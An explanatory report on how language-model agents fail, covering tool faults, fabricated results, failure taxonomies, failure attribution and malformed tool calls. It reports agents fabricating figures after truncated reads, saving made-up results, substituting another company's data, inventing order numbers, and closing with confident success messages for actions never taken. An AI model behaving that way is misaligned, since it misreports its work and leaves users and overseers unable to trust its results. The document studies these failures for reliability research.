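# How language models fail as agents: hidden errors, overconfidence and broken outputs

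## How agents work and what counts as a failure

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, book travel and gather material for reports. A chatbot's mistake results in a wrong sentence, but an agent's mistake can also result in a changed file or a payment, and the person who asked for the work often reads only a short message at the end. Many runs go wrong without any attacker, because the tools fail or the model makes mistakes, and the damage depends a good deal on whether anybody notices.

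### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. Engineers use the term *harness* for the software that supplies the model's tools, runs its calls and manages the text it reads.

Take a constructed example. A company asks an agent to total its supplier invoices for October 2026 and save the result in a spreadsheet. There are 40 invoices and the correct total is $61,200. The harness offers a tool that fetches invoices from the accounts database, a calculator, and a tool that writes spreadsheets. The run then goes like this:

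1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task and a description of each tool. A description gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the fields and types that a call must have. The invoice tool's schema might require a month and a year.
2. The model emits a tool call, which names the invoice tool and fills in October and 2026.
3. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads at its next step.
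4. The model reads the task, its own earlier call and the invoices, and emits another call, this time to the calculator. The cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps emitting calls.
5. The model writes a message with no tool call in it. The harness treats this as the final answer and hands control back to the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In one example, the model calls a command-line tool to print a project's README file. The output comes back with the same identifier as the call, and the harness appends both to the prompt. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the text may then outgrow the context window, the most that a model can process at once. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute before continuing.

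An agent's final message does little more than signal the end of a turn. Bolin points out that a programming agent's main product is usually the code it has written or edited, yet each turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop does not compare that message with the files. A run can also stop for other reasons, such as a limit on output length, and Anthropic leaves the harness to handle those.

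Tool errors reach the model through the same channel as good data. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a result carries the call's identifier, usually some content, and an optional error flag. If a weather service is down, the harness can return the error message and set the flag, but without the flag the result looks like any other. A loud fault is a tool failure that returns an explicit error message, while a quiet fault returns well-formed but wrong or incomplete data with no error message. For example, if the invoice tool delivers its results in pages and returns only the first 25 invoices, the model's context contains no sign that 15 are missing.

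Even when a fault produces an error message, the model may not see it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, has two ways to report errors. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a bad argument, such as a departure date in the past, produces an error inside the tool result, where the model can read it and try again. An unknown tool name or a malformed request instead produces a protocol error, which the harness may or may not pass on to the model. But Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation for one of the standard's software kits, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". The standard also lets a tool declare a schema for its output. A schema can catch a missing field or a word where a number should be, but 25 correctly formatted invoices would pass.

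### Four endings, two scores

The invoice run can end in at least four ways. A benchmark that reports a success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, scores the last three the same.

| Ending | What the user receives | Score | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | $61,200 and a working spreadsheet | 1 | None |
| Honest failure | A message that the database refused access, and no total | 0 | A delay while somebody restores access |
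| Confident wrong total | $38,450, the sum of the 25 invoices that came back | 0 | Accounts that are $22,750 short until somebody notices |
| Unusable file | A cheerful message and a spreadsheet that will not open | 0 | A few minutes if a person opens it, a missing month if an import program skips it |

The confident wrong total is a fabrication, meaning a specific wrong or unsupported result stated as fact. The term does not imply intent. The total is also a silent failure, since the output gives the user no sign that the run ended with a wrong result. The spreadsheet is a broken output, meaning the next program or person cannot use it as it is.

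Real runs also end this way. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke agents' tools on purpose. In one run, an agent reported a total revenue of 32,000.00 when the right figure was $48,750, because a truncated read had returned half of the rows and the agent had added them up. Two of the four agents in the study, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had fairly close success rates (68% and 63%), but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek.

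Scoring all three bad endings as zero is fair when measuring what an agent can do, because none of them delivered what the user asked for. But the resulting success rate is a poor measure of how far to trust the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that average accuracy treats a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. Average accuracy also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, even though a user could learn to work around the first agent's failures.

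### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had a vocabulary for these things long before language models. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separated three words that everyday speech runs together. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. (Their "silent failure" is a system that delivers nothing at all, almost the reverse of the usual sense in writing about agents.)

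In the run that ends at $38,450, the fault is that the invoice tool stops after 25 rows. The error is the assumption, now in the agent's context, that those rows are the whole of October. The failure occurs when the agent delivers the wrong total. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They point out that text, which makes up much of an agent's state, complicates the scheme because an item can be intact and still wrong. Its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. Avižienis and colleagues also treat one component's failure as a fault for whatever depends on it, so the agent's wrong total becomes a fault in the company's bookkeeping.

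Any link can occur without the others. If a database locks for a second and then responds to a retry, there is a fault but no failure. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, 45.6% of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault still ended in the correct result. In 118 of those runs, the fault had no effect because the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

Errors can also be harmless. With all its tools working, the agent might mistake a credit note for an invoice, notice that the sum looks odd and correct itself. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that recovers from a malformed tool call.

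A harder case is a run that reaches the right end state by a wrong procedure, which Cao and colleagues (2026) call a "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They examined 32 runs on airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which GPT-5 earned full reward but a model acting as judge had flagged violations. They agreed with the judge on 30 of them. In seven cases, the user had confirmed a transfer or a cancellation, but the agent never made the matching tool call. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, across the whole study, 27% to 78% of the successes the benchmark reported contained some procedural violation. It distinguishes corrupt success from "false success", in which the agent closes with a confident message although the outcome is wrong.

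The task determines whether a corrupt success is only an error or also a failure. If the company's rules require the agent to check every invoice for duplicates, an agent that skips the check and reaches $61,200 by luck has failed part of its job, which the benchmark did not detect. If no such rule exists, the skipped check is an error but not a failure, because the user has lost nothing.

A task can also fail when the tools work and the agent reasons well. For example, a user may want the invoices due in October and get the ones issued in October. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a specification fault, and they concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". Benchmarks have specification faults too, so some part of any published failure rate probably comes from faults in the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that asked for a script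 without naming a file path, although the tests looked for it at a specific one. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The grader had been rejecting 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

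Finding the fault behind a failure is therefore hard. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares an agent that ignores the error message and keeps retrying a failed call with an agent that sends a valid request to a service whose interface has changed. The two look alike from outside, but the first needs a limit on retries and the second needs somebody to track changes in the service. The fault is often in the software around the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 code repositories for agent software and traced 28% of them to mismatched data formats and 22% to changes in other software that the code relied on. Weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause. The harness can even produce the failed answer itself. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, Wang and colleagues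 found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### Three questions about a failed run

Once a run has gone wrong, its cost turns largely on three questions.

Failures differ in whether the user can see that something went wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, where the system detects the failure and issues a warning, from unsignalled ones. In an agent, the final message usually has to serve as the warning, and the same model that made the mistake writes it. An agent might also raise a false alarm, such as reporting that it could not save a spreadsheet that is in the folder.

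Calibration and discrimination measure how well an agent's confidence tracks its correctness. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. Suppose an accountant receives a thousand monthly totals, each with a stated confidence, and wants to check only the doubtful ones. If the agent marks every total 70% and is right 70% of the time, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and she still has to check all thousand. Rabanser and colleagues group both measures under predictability, which they list as one part of reliability, alongside consistency over repeated runs, robustness and safety.

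An output is usable if the next step can process it. That step may be a person with a spreadsheet program or an import script that expects a number in a certain cell. A person could work with "a little over sixty-one thousand dollars", but the script would fail. A usable output can still be wrong. An incorrect figure of $38,450 in a valid spreadsheet passes through every later step without causing an error, so it can do more harm than a corrupt file.

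### What a test can check

The most direct check compares the agent's answer with one worked out in advance, and it gives consistent results. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs by kind of behaviour, such as retry loops and drift from the goal, and the two agreed on 67% of the runs. When the same models compared final answers with the truth and labelled each one correct, fabricated or honest failure, they agreed on 94%. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 for the first task and 0.91 for the second. But this check covers only the text of the final answer, so it would pass a message that gives the right total even if the spreadsheet delivered with it will not open.

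To tell whether an agent has completed its task, the tester has to look at the end state, which is what the files, databases or accounts contain after the run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test for silent failures must also check what the agent told the user, because the end state doesn't include it.

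The trace is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result. In the invoice case, it would show that 25 rows came back and that the agent never requested the next page. But someone has to read the trace, and traces are long. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to read the traces of their 95 failed runs and did not measure how closely human readers would agree with it.

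When a fixed rule cannot determine whether an agent has failed, a person or another model has to judge. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the standard, though it is slow and expensive, and advises comparing model judges with human experts frequently. Model judges also make mistakes. In the two GPT-5 cases where Cao and colleagues overruled their model judge, it had attributed the simulation's behaviour to the agent.

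Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The corrupt successes are a reason to grade the path too. The two approaches seem compatible if the tester decides beforehand which steps are part of the task. A test of the invoice agent can ignore the order of its queries and still check the trace to see whether the agent fetched invoices 26 to 40.

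## Sorting failures by reading the record of a run

The oldest way to learn how agents fail is to read their traces. Researchers collect a batch of runs and write a short label, called a code, next to each thing that went wrong. They merge codes that describe the same problem until they have a workable taxonomy, or list of categories. Two people then use it to label the same traces independently, and the researchers measure how often the two agree.

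The failure categories depend heavily on how readers' notes are merged. In the invoice run, one reader might write "never requested the second page" and another "took 25 rows for the whole month". A programmer repairing the agent may want to keep these notes separate, while an accountant deciding whether to trust the total would not care about the difference.

### Four patterns in 900 traces

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read traces by hand from KAMI, a benchmark of office-style tasks: creating files, extracting lines from long texts, analysing CSV files (tables stored as plain text) and querying databases in SQL. The traces covered 30 runs of each of ten tasks by each of three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Roig started without categories. When a pattern appeared in one model's traces, Roig looked for it in the others'.

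Four patterns recurred. One is acting on a guess that the agent could have checked. Granite filtered a database on the region code "SW" without looking up the database's codes. The query matched nothing, and the model accepted the resulting zero. Another is substituting something plausible for something missing. DeepSeek searched for a company, found that it was not in the database, and then reported figures for a company with a similar name instead of the correct answer, 0.

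Irrelevant data also misled all three models. In a task about revenue, one column already held the value of each order, but the models multiplied it by base prices from a table the task did not need. This mistake accounts for all ten of DeepSeek's failures in 30 runs of that task. In the last pattern, execution breaks down under strain. Granite once left the closing brace off a tool call. It then got an error message about the format and failed 19 more times to fix the call. When Maverick could not get its Python code to work, it saved made-up results: 100 customers with an average age of 35.5.

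Roig concludes that recovering from errors mattered more than avoiding them. Maverick succeeded in 22 of its 30 runs on one CSV task, and in 21 of those it made a mistake and then corrected it, for example after an impossible average customer age of 0.0 revealed the error.

Newer models have superseded all three, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Roig also reports no check of agreement between coders. Some of the failures may be partly due to the task. With added instructions to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 for a missing company, DeepSeek's average success on the company task rose from 52.9% to 87.5%.

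### Larger taxonomies and what they count

Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from 397 failure records in research papers, then tested and extended it on 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. They merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. They rechecked the earlier records after each change and ended with 65 types. The failures recorded in papers differed greatly from those on GitHub.

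| Kind of failure | Share of literature records | Share of GitHub episodes |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out and revising the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Neither column shows how often deployed agents fail. A changed interface produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a bug report, whereas a poor plan may produce nothing to report. Researchers write about planning because it interests them. Li and colleagues warn against reading the shares as prevalence, and their checks cannot distinguish a failure that never happened from one that nobody reported. They also tested the finished list on 69 failure records from later papers, and 68 fitted. That is good coverage, although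 a list of 65 types that includes some catch-alls should cover almost everything.

Even a single model's behavior changes with the task. In 27 of 30 runs of one of Roig's database tasks, DeepSeek looked up the valid region codes before filtering. A study with only database tasks would have made the model look careful, but in a task with four CSV files, all ten of its failures came from looking at too little of the data.

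In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used an existing taxonomy to label 310 new runs in which an agent had to diagnose faults in simulated IT operations. The taxonomy, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), lists 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 traces. The modes cover system design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result.

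Gemini-3-Flash had an average recall (the share of true causes it named) of 75.5%, compared with 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker models also failed in more ways per run. A failed Gemini run showed 2.6 of the 14 failure modes on average, a failed Kimi run 4.7 and a failed GPT-OSS run 5.3. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped without checking its conclusion. GPT-OSS lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its traces, which Gemini never did, and its actions did not match its stated reasoning in 94% of traces.

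Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher counts as cascades, in which one early error causes the rest. That may be right, but a count of failure modes per run shows only which problems occurred together. A failure mode can also be common but harmless. More than 90% of Kimi's successful runs contained repeated steps, and an agent waiting for a server to recover should check it repeatedly.

Sebin and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones to find which failure modes matter. The approach is sensible, but their conclusions are inconsistent. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the problems agents can recover from.

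*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merges more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers, including MAST's 14 modes and seven types of tool-call error, into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and flaws in the benchmarks. Some of the merging is debatable. For example, the paper groups inventing function names with making the wrong number of function calls because both concern identifying tools, but a programmer would probably fix the two differently.

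Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that taxonomies built by separate teams overlap, though they concede that other researchers might draw the boundaries differently. But when Li and colleagues mapped their failure types onto MAST, 63% of their GitHub episodes fell into types with no counterpart in MAST.

### How often two coders agree

The formula for Cohen's kappa takes out the matches that two people would reach by assigning labels at random:

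κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ana and Ben each sort the same 100 failed runs into three categories.

| | Ben: misunderstood the task | Ben: planned badly | Ben: broken tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: misunderstood the task** | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| **Ana: planned badly** | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| **Ana: broken tool call** | 2 | 2 | 36 |

They agree on 16 + 16 + 36 = 68 of the 100 runs. Each used the three labels 30, 30 and 40 times, so they would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 34% of runs. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.52.

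Most of their disagreements are about whether the agent misunderstood the task or planned badly. If they merge those categories into "reasoning error", they agree on 92 runs. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and kappa becomes 0.40 / 0.48, or about 0.83. They have improved reliability without rereading any traces, by dropping a distinction that someone repairing the agent might have needed.

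In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, two model judges agreed more on coarse outcomes (kappa 0.91) than on fine descriptions of behaviour (kappa 0.58). Having fewer labels to choose from probably explains only part of the difference, since the judges could check outcomes, but not behaviour, against a known answer.

Clear rules help coders agree on fine categories. In a pilot, Li and colleagues' coders reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the team rewrote the definitions and the rules for borderline cases. A second person then independently coded 150 of the GitHub episodes. Kappa was 0.71 on whether the agent, its surroundings or both were responsible, and 0.65 on the type of failure. On 80 records from the literature, the two coders agreed better on the type (0.72) than on the stage of work where the failure belonged (0.61), even though there were 65 types and only five stages.

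Model judges could read far more traces than people can, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Roig tried using several models from 2025 to label the traces before resorting to manual reading. The models produced plausible patterns and cited specific runs, but their findings did not always hold up when checked against the traces.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A failure may become visible long after the step that caused it. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. At step 5, an agent assumes that a network parameter is 40 without opening the configuration. It reuses the value at step 12 and shows the user a wrong result at step 20. The user replies that the configuration specifies 42. Someone who classifies the failure by where it appears would record a calculation error at step 20, and a programmer might then look for a fault in the arithmetic.

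Researchers call the search for step 5 "failure attribution". *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies exactly that step.

The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). People marked one decisive step in each run. The set has 126 short traces, with about nine steps each, and 58 longer ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported that models reading the traces one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases. They came within three steps in about 60%, but that margin covers most of a nine-step trace.

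Newer methods do more than prompt a model to read the record. AgenTracer, for example, is a judge with extra training for the task. Jiang and colleagues have a model label steps as the origin, the carrier or the visible symptom of an error, and then work backwards from the symptom. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) converts the trace into a graph and checks it for rule violations, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a simple statistical ranker trained on the words and character strings that distinguish faulty steps from the rest.

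| Method | Test | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, with five models from 2026 | Who&When, short traces | 40–52% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with the same models | Who&When, long traces | 22–31% |
| Bi and colleagues | Who&When, short traces | 25–78% |
| Bi and colleagues | Who&When, long traces | 22–34% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When, short traces | 37% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 27% |
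| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, injected errors | 91% |

A random guess finds the step in about 12% of the short traces, so all of these methods do better than chance there. But on long traces they still miss the step about two-thirds of the time or more. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task, and the model that did best on short traces, Gemini-3.8-Flash, came second from last on long ones.

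The 91% may depend on how Who&When Pro was built. *ReCast* (2026) describes the method as injecting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The advantage is that the cause of each failure is known, so nobody has to judge it afterwards. But injection can leave marks unrelated to the error.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these traces from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, so the faulty step was simply the last one with reasoning. A classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 traces. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole trace, found it in between 56% and 59% of them.

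On a different benchmark with both kinds of failure, a similar word classifier found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. Duan and colleagues' ranker also scores each step by its wording, which may be why it does so much worse on natural failures. On injected errors from agent systems it had not trained on, the ranker found 49.0% of the faulty steps, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

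Natural failures pose a different problem because people disagree about which agent and step were responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked three experienced developers to label the failures in TraceElephant. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for more than two coders. Before any discussion, it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. All three developers accepted the final labels after discussion. A method that misses the labelled step may therefore have picked one that a competent developer also considered.

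Bi and colleagues object that Who&When typically marks the first potential mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. They instead seek the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and does not attribute each failure to a single error. Several people judge every step separately, and the dataset keeps their disagreements, since people with different ideas of the right strategy can reasonably blame different steps.

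A person who plans to read the trace may only need a shortlist. On the short Who&When traces, the top three steps from Duan and colleagues' ranker included the marked step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three steps chosen at random.

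## Invalid tool calls and unusable files

A malformed tool call is easier to locate than most failures, because the harness often rejects it at the step where it occurs. A file that will not open is just as easy to recognise once someone tries to open it. Software can check the format of both automatically, but these checks don't catch wrong content in a correctly formatted call or file.

### From schema to running tool

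Take a constructed example. A customer of an online shop has bought two $40 kettles in separate orders, 48213 and 48231. She writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop's support agent has a refund tool, whose schema requires a five-digit order number, an amount in dollars and one of three reasons: damaged, late or wrong item. The call passes through five stages:

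1. The harness puts the schema into the prompt, in the layout that the model learned in training. If the layout is wrong, the model may answer in ordinary prose and never call the tool.
2. The model writes the call as text, usually in JSON, a notation that pairs field names with values. It can make up a tool or a field here, or fill a field wrongly.
3. A parser finds the call in the model's text and converts it into structured data. A missing bracket can stop it.
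4. A validator compares the data with the schema. It would reject "forty dollars" where the schema requires a number.
5. The tool runs and the shop pays the refund.

In *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted models' mistakes in such calls into seven types. They used 150 queries about films, travel, patents and similar subjects, and people marked several acceptable ways to reach each answer. The examples below come from their data and from the refund case.

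| Error type | Example | Can a check of the call's form catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | The call lacks its closing bracket | Yes |
| Invented function name | The model calls a "cancel and refund" tool that does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong argument name | The model writes "releasestart" where the tool has "startyear" | Yes |
| Wrong argument type | The model writes the text "True" in place of a true-or-false value | Yes |
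| Wrong argument value | The user wants jokes about food and the model requests jokes about the workplace | Only if the value is missing or outside a fixed list |
| Too few calls | The model fetches a film's details but never looks up where to stream it | No |
| Repeated calls | The model sends an identical call again and again | Not by looking at one call |

ToolScan's harness checked for the first four types before running anything, and returned the valid names or types when a call was faulty. The best model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, completed 73% of the tasks. It scored perfectly on format and lowest, at 0.84, on making enough calls. GPT-4o scored 0.94 on format but only 0.59 on making enough calls, often because it answered the first part of a query and stopped. These models are long out of date, but the distinction between errors a validator can and cannot catch does not depend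 on their age.

A tool call can also fail without producing an error if the model writes it in the text of its message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 did this in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran. The harness treats such a message as the final answer, so a customer who asked for a refund might receive the text of the refund command instead of the money.

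Whether anyone learns of a broken tool call depends partly on the parser. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on the forum of Groq, which runs models for other firms, a user posted a failed call by Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had written the opening marker twice, put the Spanish word "función" before the tool's name and repeated part of the name ("check_check_availability"). Groq returned an error along with the failed text. Its staff later said in the thread that they had made the parser more aggressive in spotting failed attempts, so that the user's program would get an error and could retry.

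### Constrained decoding

Retrying costs time, and the second attempt may fail too. Constrained decoding prevents the malformed call in the first place. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop. The software keeps track of how far the output has got in the schema, works out which tokens could legally come next, blocks all the others, and lets the model choose from what remains. In symbols, the new probability of a token t is

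P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if the schema allows t, and 0 if it does not,

where P(t) is the model's own probability and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the support agent has written the refund call up to the amount. The model gives 50% to "4" (the start of 40), 10% to "8" (the start of 80, the price of both kettles) and 40% to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.6, and dividing by Z raises "4" to about 83% and "8" to about 17%. The agent can no longer write "forty dollars", but "4" is still five times as likely as "8", because blocking the quotation mark adds no information about how much the customer paid.

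The guarantee also holds only for schemas that the software fully supports. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained decoding systems on nearly 10,000 schemas from real projects. Without constraints, a small Llama model produced valid output for 90% of the schemas for function calls, but for only 13% of a hard set whose schemas have 100 to 500 fields each. Guidance, an open-source system, raised those figures to 96% and 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, and its output was valid for all of those. XGrammar, another open-source system, rejected few schemas, but in 38 of the 45 categories of a separate test suite it allowed some output that the schema forbids. The tools have probably improved since January 2025, but a programmer still needs to know whether a system rejects a schema it can't handle or accepts it and enforces only part of it.

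### A valid call for the wrong order

Now suppose the agent swaps two digits and requests a $40 refund on order 48231, with the reason "damaged". The call parses, and it passes validation because the order number has five digits, the amount is a number and the reason is on the list. Constrained decoding would not have prevented the error either. The payment system accepts the refund because the order exists and has the right price. The customer gets her $40, but the shop's records now show a refund for a kettle that works and none for the broken one, so somebody may later refund the broken one as well.

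A stricter schema would help a little. For each conversation, the harness could limit the allowed order numbers to the customer's own, which would protect other customers' orders. But both kettle orders would still be allowed, and catching the mistake requires comparing the call with the customer's message, which the schema does not contain.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models fill a valid structure with wrong values. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the response with the correct one. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema in 99.3% of its responses, but it got only 79.8% of individual values right, and about 47% of its responses were right in every field. The highest share of correct values by any model was 83.0% on plain text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which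 are much longer.

Those numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" is marked wrong where the answer key has "American", and a correct list in a different order also loses marks. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, and their company has a model in the ranking. Some of the errors are real, though. In one case the source described a person as a "country music artist" and the response had "American country music artist", which the source did not support. Either answer would pass a validator, because both are text of the correct type.

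### Invented arguments

An agent may also have to fill in a field it has no information for. If a customer writes only that she wants her money back for the kettle, the agent can look up her orders, ask which one she means, or make up an order number. Albayaydh and colleagues summarise NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test that gave models realistic instructions with required details missing. The models tended to make up plausible values when they should have asked a question. The usual explanation, that training rewards models for predicting the next token, seems incomplete, since a clarifying question is also a likely thing for a support agent to write next. The models in that test are two years old, so the tendency may be weaker now.

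Constrained decoding could make the problem worse. Once the model has begun a refund call, the software requires an order number before the call can end, so the model will produce five digits even if the conversation contains none. A programmer can allow for a missing number, for instance by letting the field be empty or giving the agent a separate tool for asking the customer.

The harm depends on what the tool does with the invented value. If order 90417 does not exist, the refund tool returns an error and the agent can correct itself. If the number belongs to another customer's order, the refund may go to that customer.

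Kokane and colleagues found that some models ignored optional arguments, such as sort orders and limits on the number of results, even when the query called for them. The tool then used its default settings. A user who asked for the five cheapest flights could get the first twenty in alphabetical order, and a schema validator would not catch the error because the missing arguments are optional.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

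Format constraints can prevent broken tool calls, but they could lead to more wrong ones if they make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that they do make models reason worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in free text, 75% when told to answer in JSON of any kind, and 49% when also told which fields the JSON should have. Almost all of the model's JSON parsed correctly, so unreadable answers cannot explain the drop.

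Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model produced its answer before any reasoning. This is easy to fix by reversing the order. The format restrictions sometimes helped on classification tasks, where they limited the possible answers.

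Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with a Llama model and had it reason before answering. Constrained decoding raised accuracy slightly, from 80.1% to 83.8% on GSM8K with the best system. But they compared JSON output with and without constrained decoding, whereas Tam and colleagues had mainly compared JSON with free text. Both results could be right if asking for a format lowers accuracy but enforcing it does not.

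*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Across six open-weight models, a prompt that asked for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on competition mathematics when the software enforced an XML grammar, though it gained 2 points with enforced JSON.

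The strongest defence of constrained decoding comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, who offer a proof. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the answer, and the correct answer Y* fits the format. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the next correct token by Z, which is at most 1. Over the whole answer,

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*),

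where T is the number of tokens in the answer. The correct answer can only become more likely. Their experiments, which kept the prompt and the format the same in both arms, mostly agree with this. On the last-letter task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when the software allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Such limits on the content of the answer helped more consistently than the enforcement of format alone.

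The proof has two restrictions that matter in practice. It treats the reasoning as fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside a JSON field, where the mask also affects the reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000 but the format allows only digits. With the comma blocked, the model might write 890000. A strict parser would have rejected 89,000 anyway, so by that standard nothing is lost, but a person who would have understood 89,000 now gets a figure ten times too large. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers that failed to parse, which may be one reason they found a small loss where Nguyen and colleagues found a gain.

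The mask seems fairly harmless when the model can reason first. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models think or answer in free text before formatting. An agent that reasons in free text and then emits a tool call already works this way. Very small models may need more care. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than three billion parameters, following the schema is a substantial part of the task, and that the main concern is a wrong answer in a valid schema.

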